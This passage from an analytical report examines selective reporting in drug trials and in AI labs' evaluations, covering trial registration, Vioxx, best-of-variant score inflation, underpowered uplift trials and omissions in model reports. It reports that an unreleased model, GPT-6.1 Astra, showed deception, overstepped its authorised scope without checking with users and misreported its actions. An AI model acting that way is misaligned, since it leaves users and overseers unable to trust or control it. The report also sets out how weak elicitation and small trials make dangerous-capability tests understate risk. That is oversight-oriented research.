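| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
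| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter from the COMPare team but had the best records on primary outcomes, so a journal's willingness to print corrections is a poor measure of its accuracy. Their reasons for refusing are more worrying. The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s editors replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, a task that took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who ran the registries. Both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the articles included unplanned ones.

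Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but COMPare only asked authors to disclose changes to planned outcomes. The editors' criticism of the quality of registry entries was better. For one trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period.

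The 2007 law gave readers a second version of a trial's results to compare with the article. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the two versions for phase III trials (the large trials that usually precede approval) published in high-impact journals in 2016 and early 2017. In 74% of the trials, at least one result in the registry differed from the article.

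### Do sponsors post their results?

Many sponsors post trial results late or not at all. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) carried out the first full audit under the Final Rule in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* and judged compliance "poor, and not improving". Sponsors had posted only 41% of results on time (Cardiac Interventions Today, *Study shows more than half of United States clinical trials fail*, 2020), or 64% including late results (InSight+, *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*).

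The most recent official figure comes from an internal FDA analysis (2026), which found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to be covered and past their deadline. This may be a slight improvement on the 36% missing in the 2020 audit, but the two samples may differ. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that, for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit.

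The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who write about the FDA, think most reporting lapses have more ordinary causes, such as missed deadlines, staff turnover or a sponsor that no longer exists. The 2020 audit offers some support for their view. Universities, hospitals and government bodies broke the rules far more often than companies did, though they usually have less money at stake in a result. None of these figures shows whether the missing results are mostly negative, which would distort the record.

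The FDA has rarely punished anyone. It can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, according to *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results* by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. It usually begins with a warning called a pre-notice. Wicks and Clissold count 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021, when the FDA issued its first. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists all eight and shows no fines. On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

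Outsiders have had limited success in forcing the FDA to do more. A federal court in New York held that the FDA doesn't have to issue a notice until it has determined that results are missing, and that it may choose whether to make that determination, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Cracks Down on ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Failures* (2021). The FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines after the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for more transparency and for fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names the sponsors of trials with overdue results.

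Even a law without fines seems to be better than no law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that British universities had registered in the US database, mostly without any legal duty to post results there. By October 2020, only about 10% of the trials that had been complete for more than 13 months had results in the registry. Some of the universities may have published in journals instead, and universities also have a worse reporting record than companies under the US law. But those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 10% and 64%.

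### Which rule changed what?

The editors' rule of 2005 is the most likely cause of the surge in registration. The rule came before the law, the surge followed within months, and editors could enforce the rule by rejecting papers. The rule made failed trials easier to find, but it could not make anyone publish them. Editors also did not use it to stop outcome switching, since many did not think it was their job to compare the article with the plan.

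The 2007 law probably did more to make results public. Sponsors had posted hardly any results before the law, but they posted all of them for the later neurological and psychiatric drugs. However, those drugs were successful, and their makers were seeking FDA approval at the time. Sponsors of 78% of these trials posted the results within 30 days of the drug's approval. Compliance is much lower across all trials covered by the law. This suggests that companies comply partly because they need the FDA's approval, although nobody seems to have tested that directly.

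The effect of the 2017 rule is less clear. It formally closed the loophole for abandoned drugs, but a later audit found no upward trend in compliance, and the FDA has not used its power to fine.

None of the three rules reliably made journal articles match their plans. Turner and colleagues recommend registered reports for this reason, but the major medical journals have been slow to offer the format. The FDA had largely solved the problem internally before any of these rules existed. A company that wanted to sell a drug had to give FDA staff the plan before the trial and the raw data afterwards, so that they could compare the two.

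## Which results does a lab have reason to prefer?

Psychologists prefer positive results even when reviewers don't filter what they report. At two large Japanese conferences in 2013 and 2018, speakers could report almost anything, yet *A systematic review of conference papers* found clear signs that social psychologists had held back their non-significant results. A drug company's preference depends on the outcome it is measuring. It wants a positive result when it tests whether its drug relieves depression, but it would rather find no difference when it counts heart attacks among the patients.

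AI labs have reason to prefer positive results in some evaluations and null results in others. A high score on a coding or mathematics benchmark helps sell a model. But a positive result in an uplift study of a weapons-related task means that the model helps people do harm, and the lab may have to delay the release or add safeguards, so the favourable result is a null. In psychology, the favourable result is nearly always the positive one.

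Bias is harder to spot when a lab has reason to prefer positive results on some tests and null results on others. In psychology, a rate of 96% positive results looked suspicious because a field that published all its results could not plausibly reach it. A lab that published only favourable results would report strong benchmark scores and no dangerous uplift, but so would a lab that published every result for a capable, harmless model. Readers have to work out which result the lab would have wanted on each test.

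### When a warning suits the lab

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biological risk evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They note that labs arguably have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. They suggest that readers might put more trust in outside evaluators.

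But Ho and Berg's review also includes a counterexample. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, although they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons. A company that cared only about avoiding safeguards could have called the same ambiguous evidence reassuring.

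Labs can also gain from announcing a danger. A dangerous model sounds capable enough to be worth buying, particularly in cybersecurity, where customers want to find the same flaws an attacker would look for. A warning can support the case for regulation, which a lab's leaders may sincerely want, or which may burden smaller rivals more. It can also persuade governments and customers that the company is careful. And a lab can issue a warning and still release the model, as happened with Claude Opus 4.

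A lab probably has the most reason to prefer a null result when a positive one would force it to delay a model or build safeguards it doesn't yet have. Once the safeguards exist, the lab has little reason to prefer either result. It can even benefit from an alarming result by fixing the problem before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, run by Amazon and a consultancy, in which an unreleased model helped non-experts plan radiological attacks. The paper also reports that Amazon had since added safeguards and that the model no longer exceeded the paper's thresholds on a repeat test.

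### Do researchers ever favour null results?

Biologists often check that their experimental groups were comparable at the start, for example that the treated animals were no larger than the untreated ones. They want these checks to find no significant difference, because one invites criticism from reviewers. With random assignment, chance alone should make 5% of the checks significant. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, examined 250 articles from three leading behavioural ecology journals and found a significant difference in only four (1.6%), where they expected 12 or 13 (p = 0.005). The expected number was conservative because it assumed one check per article, and the articles averaged two.

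Researchers could have left out the unwelcome checks, or they could have adjusted the data until the difference stopped being significant, which Chuard and colleagues call reverse p-hacking. Small adjustments should leave a cluster of p-values just above 0.05. They found no such cluster, so they think omission is the more likely explanation, though they can't exclude adjustment. They also estimate that up to 371 further articles had the data for a check but reported no result. No product depended on these side checks.

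The stakes are much higher when results concern a drug's harms. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies that compared published with unpublished information about harms. A median of 46% of published documents contained such information, compared with 95% of unpublished documents on the same trials. Someone who read only the published versions would have missed a median of 64% of the adverse events. Still, adding the unpublished data seldom changed the direction or significance of the estimated risk, and some of the gap may exist because journal articles are shorter. Requiring researchers to fill in a standard form seems to help. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared registry entries with the matching articles for 202 trials. The registry entries reported all serious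 adverse events for each group in 99% of trials, compared with 63% for the articles.

### Vioxx

One trial of the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) illustrates both preferences. Its maker, Merck, ran the VIGOR trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. Among 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but patients who took it had more heart attacks.

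The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results of the trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen in 2000. For stomach problems, the article gave the risk of Vioxx relative to naproxen. For heart attacks, it reversed the comparison, giving the risk of naproxen relative to Vioxx as 0.2. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, argues that this obscured the main finding that heart attacks were more than four times as common on Vioxx. The article also suggested, without offering evidence, that naproxen protected the heart, but the trial had no placebo group to test this. Berman adds that the journal also profited from the article by selling 929,000 reprints, mostly to Merck.

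The article left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. Five years later, the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Including them raises the number of heart attacks in the Vioxx group from 17 to 20, against 4 in the comparison group, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00. Someone had also deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

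The authors argued, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ (2006), that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date Merck had fixed in advance, and that they made no real difference to the conclusions. The numbers supported the second point, since the excess was statistically significant either way. But Merck's cut-off for heart problems was a month earlier than its cut-off for stomach problems, where it hoped Vioxx would look better. The journal's editors called the earlier date an "untenable feature of trial design". Heinley (2006), writing for Merck in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false".

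Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed that the drug itself raised the risk of cardiovascular events. In that trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, 59 patients on Vioxx had serious cardiovascular events, compared with 34 on placebo. More than 80 million people had taken the drug by the time Merck withdrew it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. McCaslin and colleagues cite Vioxx, along with tobacco and Volkswagen's emissions tests, as a warning about companies' safety claims for AI.

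### Picking the luckiest score

A lab that wants a high benchmark score can get one without cheating on any single test, by testing several variants of a model and reporting the best score. Suppose it trains 10 variants, each with a true accuracy of 70%. On a test of 200 questions, luck gives each variant's score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 10 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So the best variant will score about 75%, although it is no better than the others. The expected inflation is 0.56 standard deviations with two variants and 2.5 with 100.

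All 10 scores are genuine, and the lab may sincerely believe it has found its best model. A reader who sees only the top score can't correct for the other nine. The example assumes each variant's luck is independent, but variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If they shared three quarters of the variance in their luck, the inflation would halve, to about 2.5 points. If some variants really are better, part of the winner's lead is real, and the lab could find out how much by testing the winner again on new questions.

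If a lab ran a dangerous-capability test on 10 equally capable variants and reported only the lowest score, it would understate the danger by the same 1.54 standard deviations. Some companies have privately tested several variants on general benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that similar problems could arise with safety tests.

### A trial too small to find anything

As in psychology, the easiest way to get a null result is to recruit too few people. A model that raises performance by 0.8 standard deviations has a large effect, enough for the average person with the model to outperform about 79% of the people without it. Yet in an uplift study with 10 people per arm, a standard two-sided t-test would find that effect significant only about 40% of the time.

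With so few people, the difference between the groups has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to count as significant. A trial that measured the true effect exactly would therefore still report "no significant uplift". Its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.14 to 1.74, which includes both zero and twice the true effect.

Such a null result is only weak evidence against dangerous uplift. A reader might start out thinking it equally likely that the model gives no uplift and that it gives a dangerous uplift of 0.8 standard deviations. The study would find no significant uplift 97.5% of the time in the first case and about 60% of the time in the second, so after seeing the null result, the reader should still put the chance of dangerous uplift at about 38%. The lab would need 26 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting uplift that large, or 34 for a 90% chance.

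### Making the lab show that the effect is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that the model has no effect, and weak data fail to reject that assumption. In an equivalence test, the evaluator states the smallest effect that would matter, assumes the true effect is at least that large, and tests whether the data rule this out. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend using two one-sided tests, one against a positive effect of that size or larger and one against a negative effect of that size or larger. If both tests reject their assumptions at the 5% level, which is the same as the 90% confidence interval lying wholly inside the stated limits, the evaluator can treat the effect as negligible.

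*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that running an equivalence test alongside an ordinary significance test can give four results. The effect may be different from zero, negligible, both (real but too small to matter) or neither, which Lakens calls "undetermined". If the tolerable limit were 0.8 standard deviations, the 10-person trial that measured 0.8 would be undetermined. Reporting it as "no significant uplift" makes a lack of evidence sound reassuring.

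A lab worried about misuse can test only whether its model's effect is below an upper limit, because it doesn't need to rule out that the model makes people worse at a dangerous task. Medical researchers do much the same in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the comparison by more than a tolerable margin. According to Lakens, excluding an effect of 0.8 standard deviations in both directions requires 28 people per group for 80% power, and excluding 0.5 requires 70. Testing only the upper limit reduces those numbers to about 21 and 51.

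The table compares the two rules. The risky model has a true effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which is also the limit in the non-inferiority test, and the harmless model has no effect.

| People per arm | Risky model passes as "no significant uplift" | Risky model passes non-inferiority test | Harmless model passes non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 53% |
| 25 | 21% | 5% | 87% |
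| 50 | 2% | 5% | 99% |

A lab that wants to release a risky model does better with a smaller trial under the ordinary rule. Under the non-inferiority rule, a smaller trial doesn't help a risky model pass and makes a harmless one more likely to fail, so the lab has a reason to recruit more people. With 50 people per arm, the choice of rule hardly matters for an effect this large, but it would still matter if the lab could tolerate only a much smaller effect.

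The FDA used this approach for diabetes drugs. *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes the FDA's 2008 guidance, which required companies to compare cardiovascular events in patients on the new drug with those in the control group. The FDA would consider approval only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company also had to run a safety trial after approval. So a drug with an estimated relative risk of 1.0 would still fail if the interval ran from 0.5 to 2.0. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* lists underpowered studies among the things that prevented approval, and attributes a significant increase in cardiovascular trials to the requirements. *DPP-4 inhibitors and GLP-1RAs* notes that the FDA updated the guidance in 2020.

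### Fixing a weak test in advance

Preregistration would stop a lab from changing its plan after seeing the results, but it wouldn't ensure the plan was good. A lab could register a trial with 10 people per arm, follow the plan, disclose everything and still have a 60% chance of missing a large effect. Merck's cut-off date for counting heart attacks was also fixed in advance, according to the trial's authors.

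Weak elicitation is a worse problem than a small sample, because recruiting more people doesn't fix it. A lab could register a plan to test the model with a basic prompt, no tools and a single attempt at each question. A bigger sample or a non-inferiority test would then only give a more precise measure of what the model can do when badly set up. McCaslin and colleagues note that safeguards left active during a test can also lower the score, and that readers may be unable to tell whether this happened. Ho and Berg add that an uplift trial may understate the danger if it is too short or its participants lack a real attacker's motivation. It may overstate the danger if the task is too easy or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get.

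The tolerable limit can also be too high. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a limit use the smallest effect their sample has enough power to examine. That is reasonable when little depends on the answer, but in a safety test the amount of danger deemed acceptable would then depend on how many participants the lab could afford to recruit. With 10 people per arm, the limit would be roughly 1.3 standard deviations. Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to justify their limits openly, which at least lets critics challenge the reasoning.

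The Amazon trial shows that careful rules can still favour a null result. Gupta and colleagues set their criteria before collecting data and recruited far more people than most such trials, with about 45 in each of three groups for most types of weapon. One group wrote attack plans with the model, one wrote them with only a search engine, and one wrote them with a search engine and then revised them with the model. Uplift counted as "material" only if an improvement was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Anything less, including an inconclusive result, counted as no material uplift.

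The correction guards against false alarms, which suits a psychologist looking for positive results, but it makes false reassurance more likely in a safety test. If it covered 20 comparisons, for instance, the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations in the plans written from scratch would fall from nearly 80% to about 40%. The 10% requirement also makes false reassurance more likely, because a model with a true effect of exactly 10% would measure below the bar in about half of all trials, however large they were. The trial did find material uplift for radiological weapons, so the criteria could be met. But its null results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are weaker evidence than they would be if the data had excluded a 10% improvement.

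A registered plan would let outsiders see these weaknesses before the trial began, but it wouldn't oblige the lab to fix them. In a registered report, reviewers can send the plan back. *Cortex* requires 90% power for every test, so its reviewers would have to reject the 10-person trial if the effect to detect were 0.8 standard deviations. They would make that decision before anyone knew whether the result would suit the lab.

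## What do labs leave out of their published evaluations?

Outsiders usually learn that a lab has left something out from somebody else who had the missing information, such as the operator of a public leaderboard or the organisation that wrote the test. Occasionally the lab admits to the gap. In the known cases, labs kept results private, never ran a test, or published scores without enough detail for readers to interpret them. A public register of planned tests would expose the private results, but it would not reveal a test that nobody had planned.

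### Private scores on a public leaderboard

The clearest evidence that labs withhold results concerns ordinary chat performance. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, much as chess federations use games to rate players.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that labs could enter several variants of an unreleased model under codenames, see how each one scored, and publish a score only for the variant they released. Between January and March 2025, academic labs tested no private variants, Google tested 10, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret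 images.

Singh and colleagues could not measure how much Meta gained because they did not see the private scores. Instead, they entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the company where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. LMArena, the company behind the site, was therefore right to reply that the difference was statistical noise, but a lab that sees both scores can still publish the higher one.

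The size of the advantage is disputed.

| Source of estimate | Variants tested | Gain from keeping the best score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | About 100 points | Simulation |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 points | Simulation |
| LMArena | 50 | About 11 points | Its own analysis, with 3,000 votes |

The first two figures can't both be right, because testing more variants should increase the gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, an amount Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. As a rough check, if 27 equally good variants had margins of error as wide as those of the identical copies, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would shrink the margins, which may be why LMArena's figure is lower.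 A gain of 100 points would require some variants to be much better than others, at least at pleasing Arena's voters.

Meta entered one version of Llama 4 on a leaderboard and released a different one to the public. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

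LMArena denied favouring anyone. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and said any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Cohere competes on the leaderboard. Google DeepMind disputed some of the paper's numbers, according to Particle.news' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns*.

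Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets labs test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena now marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. Those new votes amount to a second test of the winning variant, so they should gradually remove the luck from its score, but readers can't learn from them how many other variants the lab tested.

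Arena has a stricter rule for models that are already public. Once it starts testing one, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score when the test ends. This resembles in-principle acceptance. Arena defends its looser rule for unreleased models by saying that companies try many variants privately anyway, and that public testing lets users influence which ones move forward.

Outsiders know about Meta's 27 variants only because Meta tested them on another organization's website, and they cannot count the variants a lab tests on its own computers.

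### Missing uplift trials

It can be hard to tell whether a lab withheld a dangerous-capability result or never ran the test. For the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, looked for human uplift trials at seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. It found one, at Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards.

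A company marked "none" in the index may still have run a trial. OpenAI published one in January 2024, in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked with or without GPT-4. OpenAI is marked "none", presumably because the index assessed more recent models.

Meta's entry is also "none", but its documentation for Llama 4 mentions an uplift trial with novices without giving any results or numbers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the trial found uplift, found none, or was too small to settle the question. Even a sentence giving the number of participants and the size of the difference would have helped, and would have been no use to an attacker.

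The count of one is now out of date. Anthropic has run more trials, including one in 2026 with biologists with PhDs. Amazon, which the index did not cover, published the trial by Gupta and colleagues. Published trials still come from only a few companies.

Labs have also released versions of a model that their reports did not cover. In December 2024, OpenAI drew criticism for a safety report whose benchmark results came from a different version of the model than the one it deployed. In 2026, it published a system card for GPT-5.4 that did not cover the Pro version. OpenAI may have tested the Pro version and withheld the results, or assumed that they would be close enough to the published ones.

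### Scores without the details

When a lab does publish a test, readers can check what the lab says about its method. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which they had all helped write. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available.

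Two of the researchers independently graded most of the benchmarks, and all three met to resolve disagreements. They sent their grades to the labs and considered any objections. The researchers gave credit for details a lab had withheld as sensitive if an outside party had confirmed them. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one benchmark.

At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, and eight of those in full. But no lab came close to that on any one benchmark. The best-documented benchmark in the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least in part, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Two of the o3 benchmarks met 11 of 20 and 8 of 22.

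None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. None included an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The last omission gives a lab the most freedom in interpreting its results. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally, but neither explained which combinations of results would change its conclusion. If a model crosses the thresholds on four tests out of ten, a lab without a rule for combining results can call the overall result either reassuring or worrying.

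STREAM came out after all three reports, so these grades don't mean that the labs broke a promise. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. Their case studies are more persuasive than the totals because they show what readers would have learned from the missing details.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed readers that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores that other researchers had already published. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the experts answered a harder version of one test.

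Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example. Without one, readers can't tell whether a high score means the model recalls facts or can plan.

The o3 case concerns a virology test in which models troubleshoot lab protocols. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's readers would therefore have seen no sign of the clear gain that the harder format showed.

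OpenAI probably wasn't hiding anything, since it named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. The two versions also had slightly different questions. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, though 59% seems low for a ceiling. OpenAI could choose between two defensible formats that led to different conclusions, and its readers saw results from only one.

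Nobody seems to have graded the 2026 reports against STREAM. The closest figure is the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on far more than their evaluations. That average fell from 58 to 40 over two editions, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). Reed and colleagues, however, had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

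OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists the evaluations used to assess each capability threshold separately from "additional informational assessments", which makes it easier to see which tests mattered. But without a dated plan, readers can't rule out that OpenAI moved a test from one list to the other after seeing the result.

### Models that labs never release

Psychologists call unpublished studies the file drawer. AI labs could have a file drawer of evaluations of unreleased models, because a lab normally publishes a model report only when it releases the model. Drug companies had a similar file drawer of trials of abandoned drugs before the 2017 rule.

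OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed this on 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

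OpenAI did not deny the failure or play it down, but it seems to have published no separate report on GPT-6.1. The public therefore knows the direction of two results but not their size, or how the model did on other tests. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have announced the cancellation if the newspaper hadn't reported it first.

Failed models change how readers should interpret the next success. Suppose a model with a serious flaw has a 20% chance of passing a lab's tests by luck. If the lab keeps retraining the model and tests five versions in all without fixing the flaw, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Someone who read only the report on the passing version would be far too confident in it. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.2, which followed in November, passed this way, but readers can judge that possibility only if they know how many versions failed and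 what the lab changed between attempts.

OpenAI has also volunteered bad news about a model before releasing it. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra and that it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is evidence against a policy of silence, but weaker evidence about how OpenAI would treat a failed model, since it still intended to release Astra.

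Anthropic disclosed less about test results, but in a risk report published on 14 August 2026 it revealed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5, scoring about 1.5 points higher on the company's own capability index, with wide error bars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before deployment.

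If nobody ran the remaining tests, Anthropic had no results to suppress. But an unreleased model can still cause harm if staff use it. OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, so it also produces results on models that may never have a public report.

The Anthropic report also contains a known omission. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident it considered among the most informative about alignment, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic printed the objection and called the criticisms fair, but kept the incident redacted. A review by the company's own model is a weak substitute for an outside audit, but it does let readers know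 that something is missing, which they rarely learn when a lab withholds a test.

### Innocent reasons for leaving things out

Labs work to tight deadlines, so staff may not have time to write up every test. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September 2026 and had planned GPT-6.1 for October.

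Some details would be hazardous to publish, including example questions about weapons and the prompts that elicited a model's best performance. Publishing a whole benchmark can also ruin it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed. Elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable.

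Sometimes a lab doesn't know that it has something to report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Its first risk report, in February 2026, missed the problem because staff had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap and revised its February assessment from "very low" risk to "low".

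Academic researchers also leave out details. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law, and found 18,574. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. Of all the full-text papers, 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Most of these researchers presumably had little to gain from hiding these details, so a missing detail in a lab's report is weak evidence that the lab had a motive to hide it.

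Deadlines and security don't easily explain why Google DeepMind left out expert scores that other researchers had already published. A lab could list every type of test it ran, and note which results it withheld, without revealing any questions or methods.

### The missing denominator

This evidence shows that labs leave things out, but not how often they suppress results they dislike. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many tests a lab ran, and no outsider does. Turner and colleagues could calculate it for antidepressants only because the FDA had a list of the trials.

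Suppose a lab publishes 40 tests for dangerous capabilities, all with reassuring results. The report would look the same whether the lab ran only those 40 or ran 50 and withheld ten alarming ones. Counting the omissions that outsiders discover wouldn't show how much labs leave out, because some kinds are easier to discover than others. Outsiders can notice a missing expert score by reading the report, but they would usually need a leak to learn of an unreported trial.

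The known omissions fit the pattern we would expect if labs favoured high scores on ordinary tests and low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Private testing on Arena made models look better at chat, while the missing expert scores and the easier virology format made models look less worrying than fuller reporting would have. This adds only a little evidence, because it rests on a few cases that critics picked out, at least one of which has a good innocent explanation, and labs have also disclosed results that made them look bad.

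Even with a complete log from inside a lab, we couldn't calculate the share of tests it leaves unpublished without a rule for what counts as a test. If a lab runs one benchmark on 27 versions of a model, with three prompts and two answer formats, it has 162 scores. Publishing only one of them leaves out more than 99% of the tests if each score counts as a test, but none if the whole benchmark counts as one test.

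## How have labs run and interpreted their own uplift trials?

Uplift trials are easier to count than benchmark scores because a company has to recruit participants and pay experts to grade their work. Most of the published figures come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and none appears to have publicly registered a plan before a trial. Their policies described the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards in words rather than numbers, such as whether a model could "significantly help" someone make a weapon. Each company therefore had to decide what its own results meant, and Anthropic later changed some of its policy's wording.

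### OpenAI's correction for multiple tests

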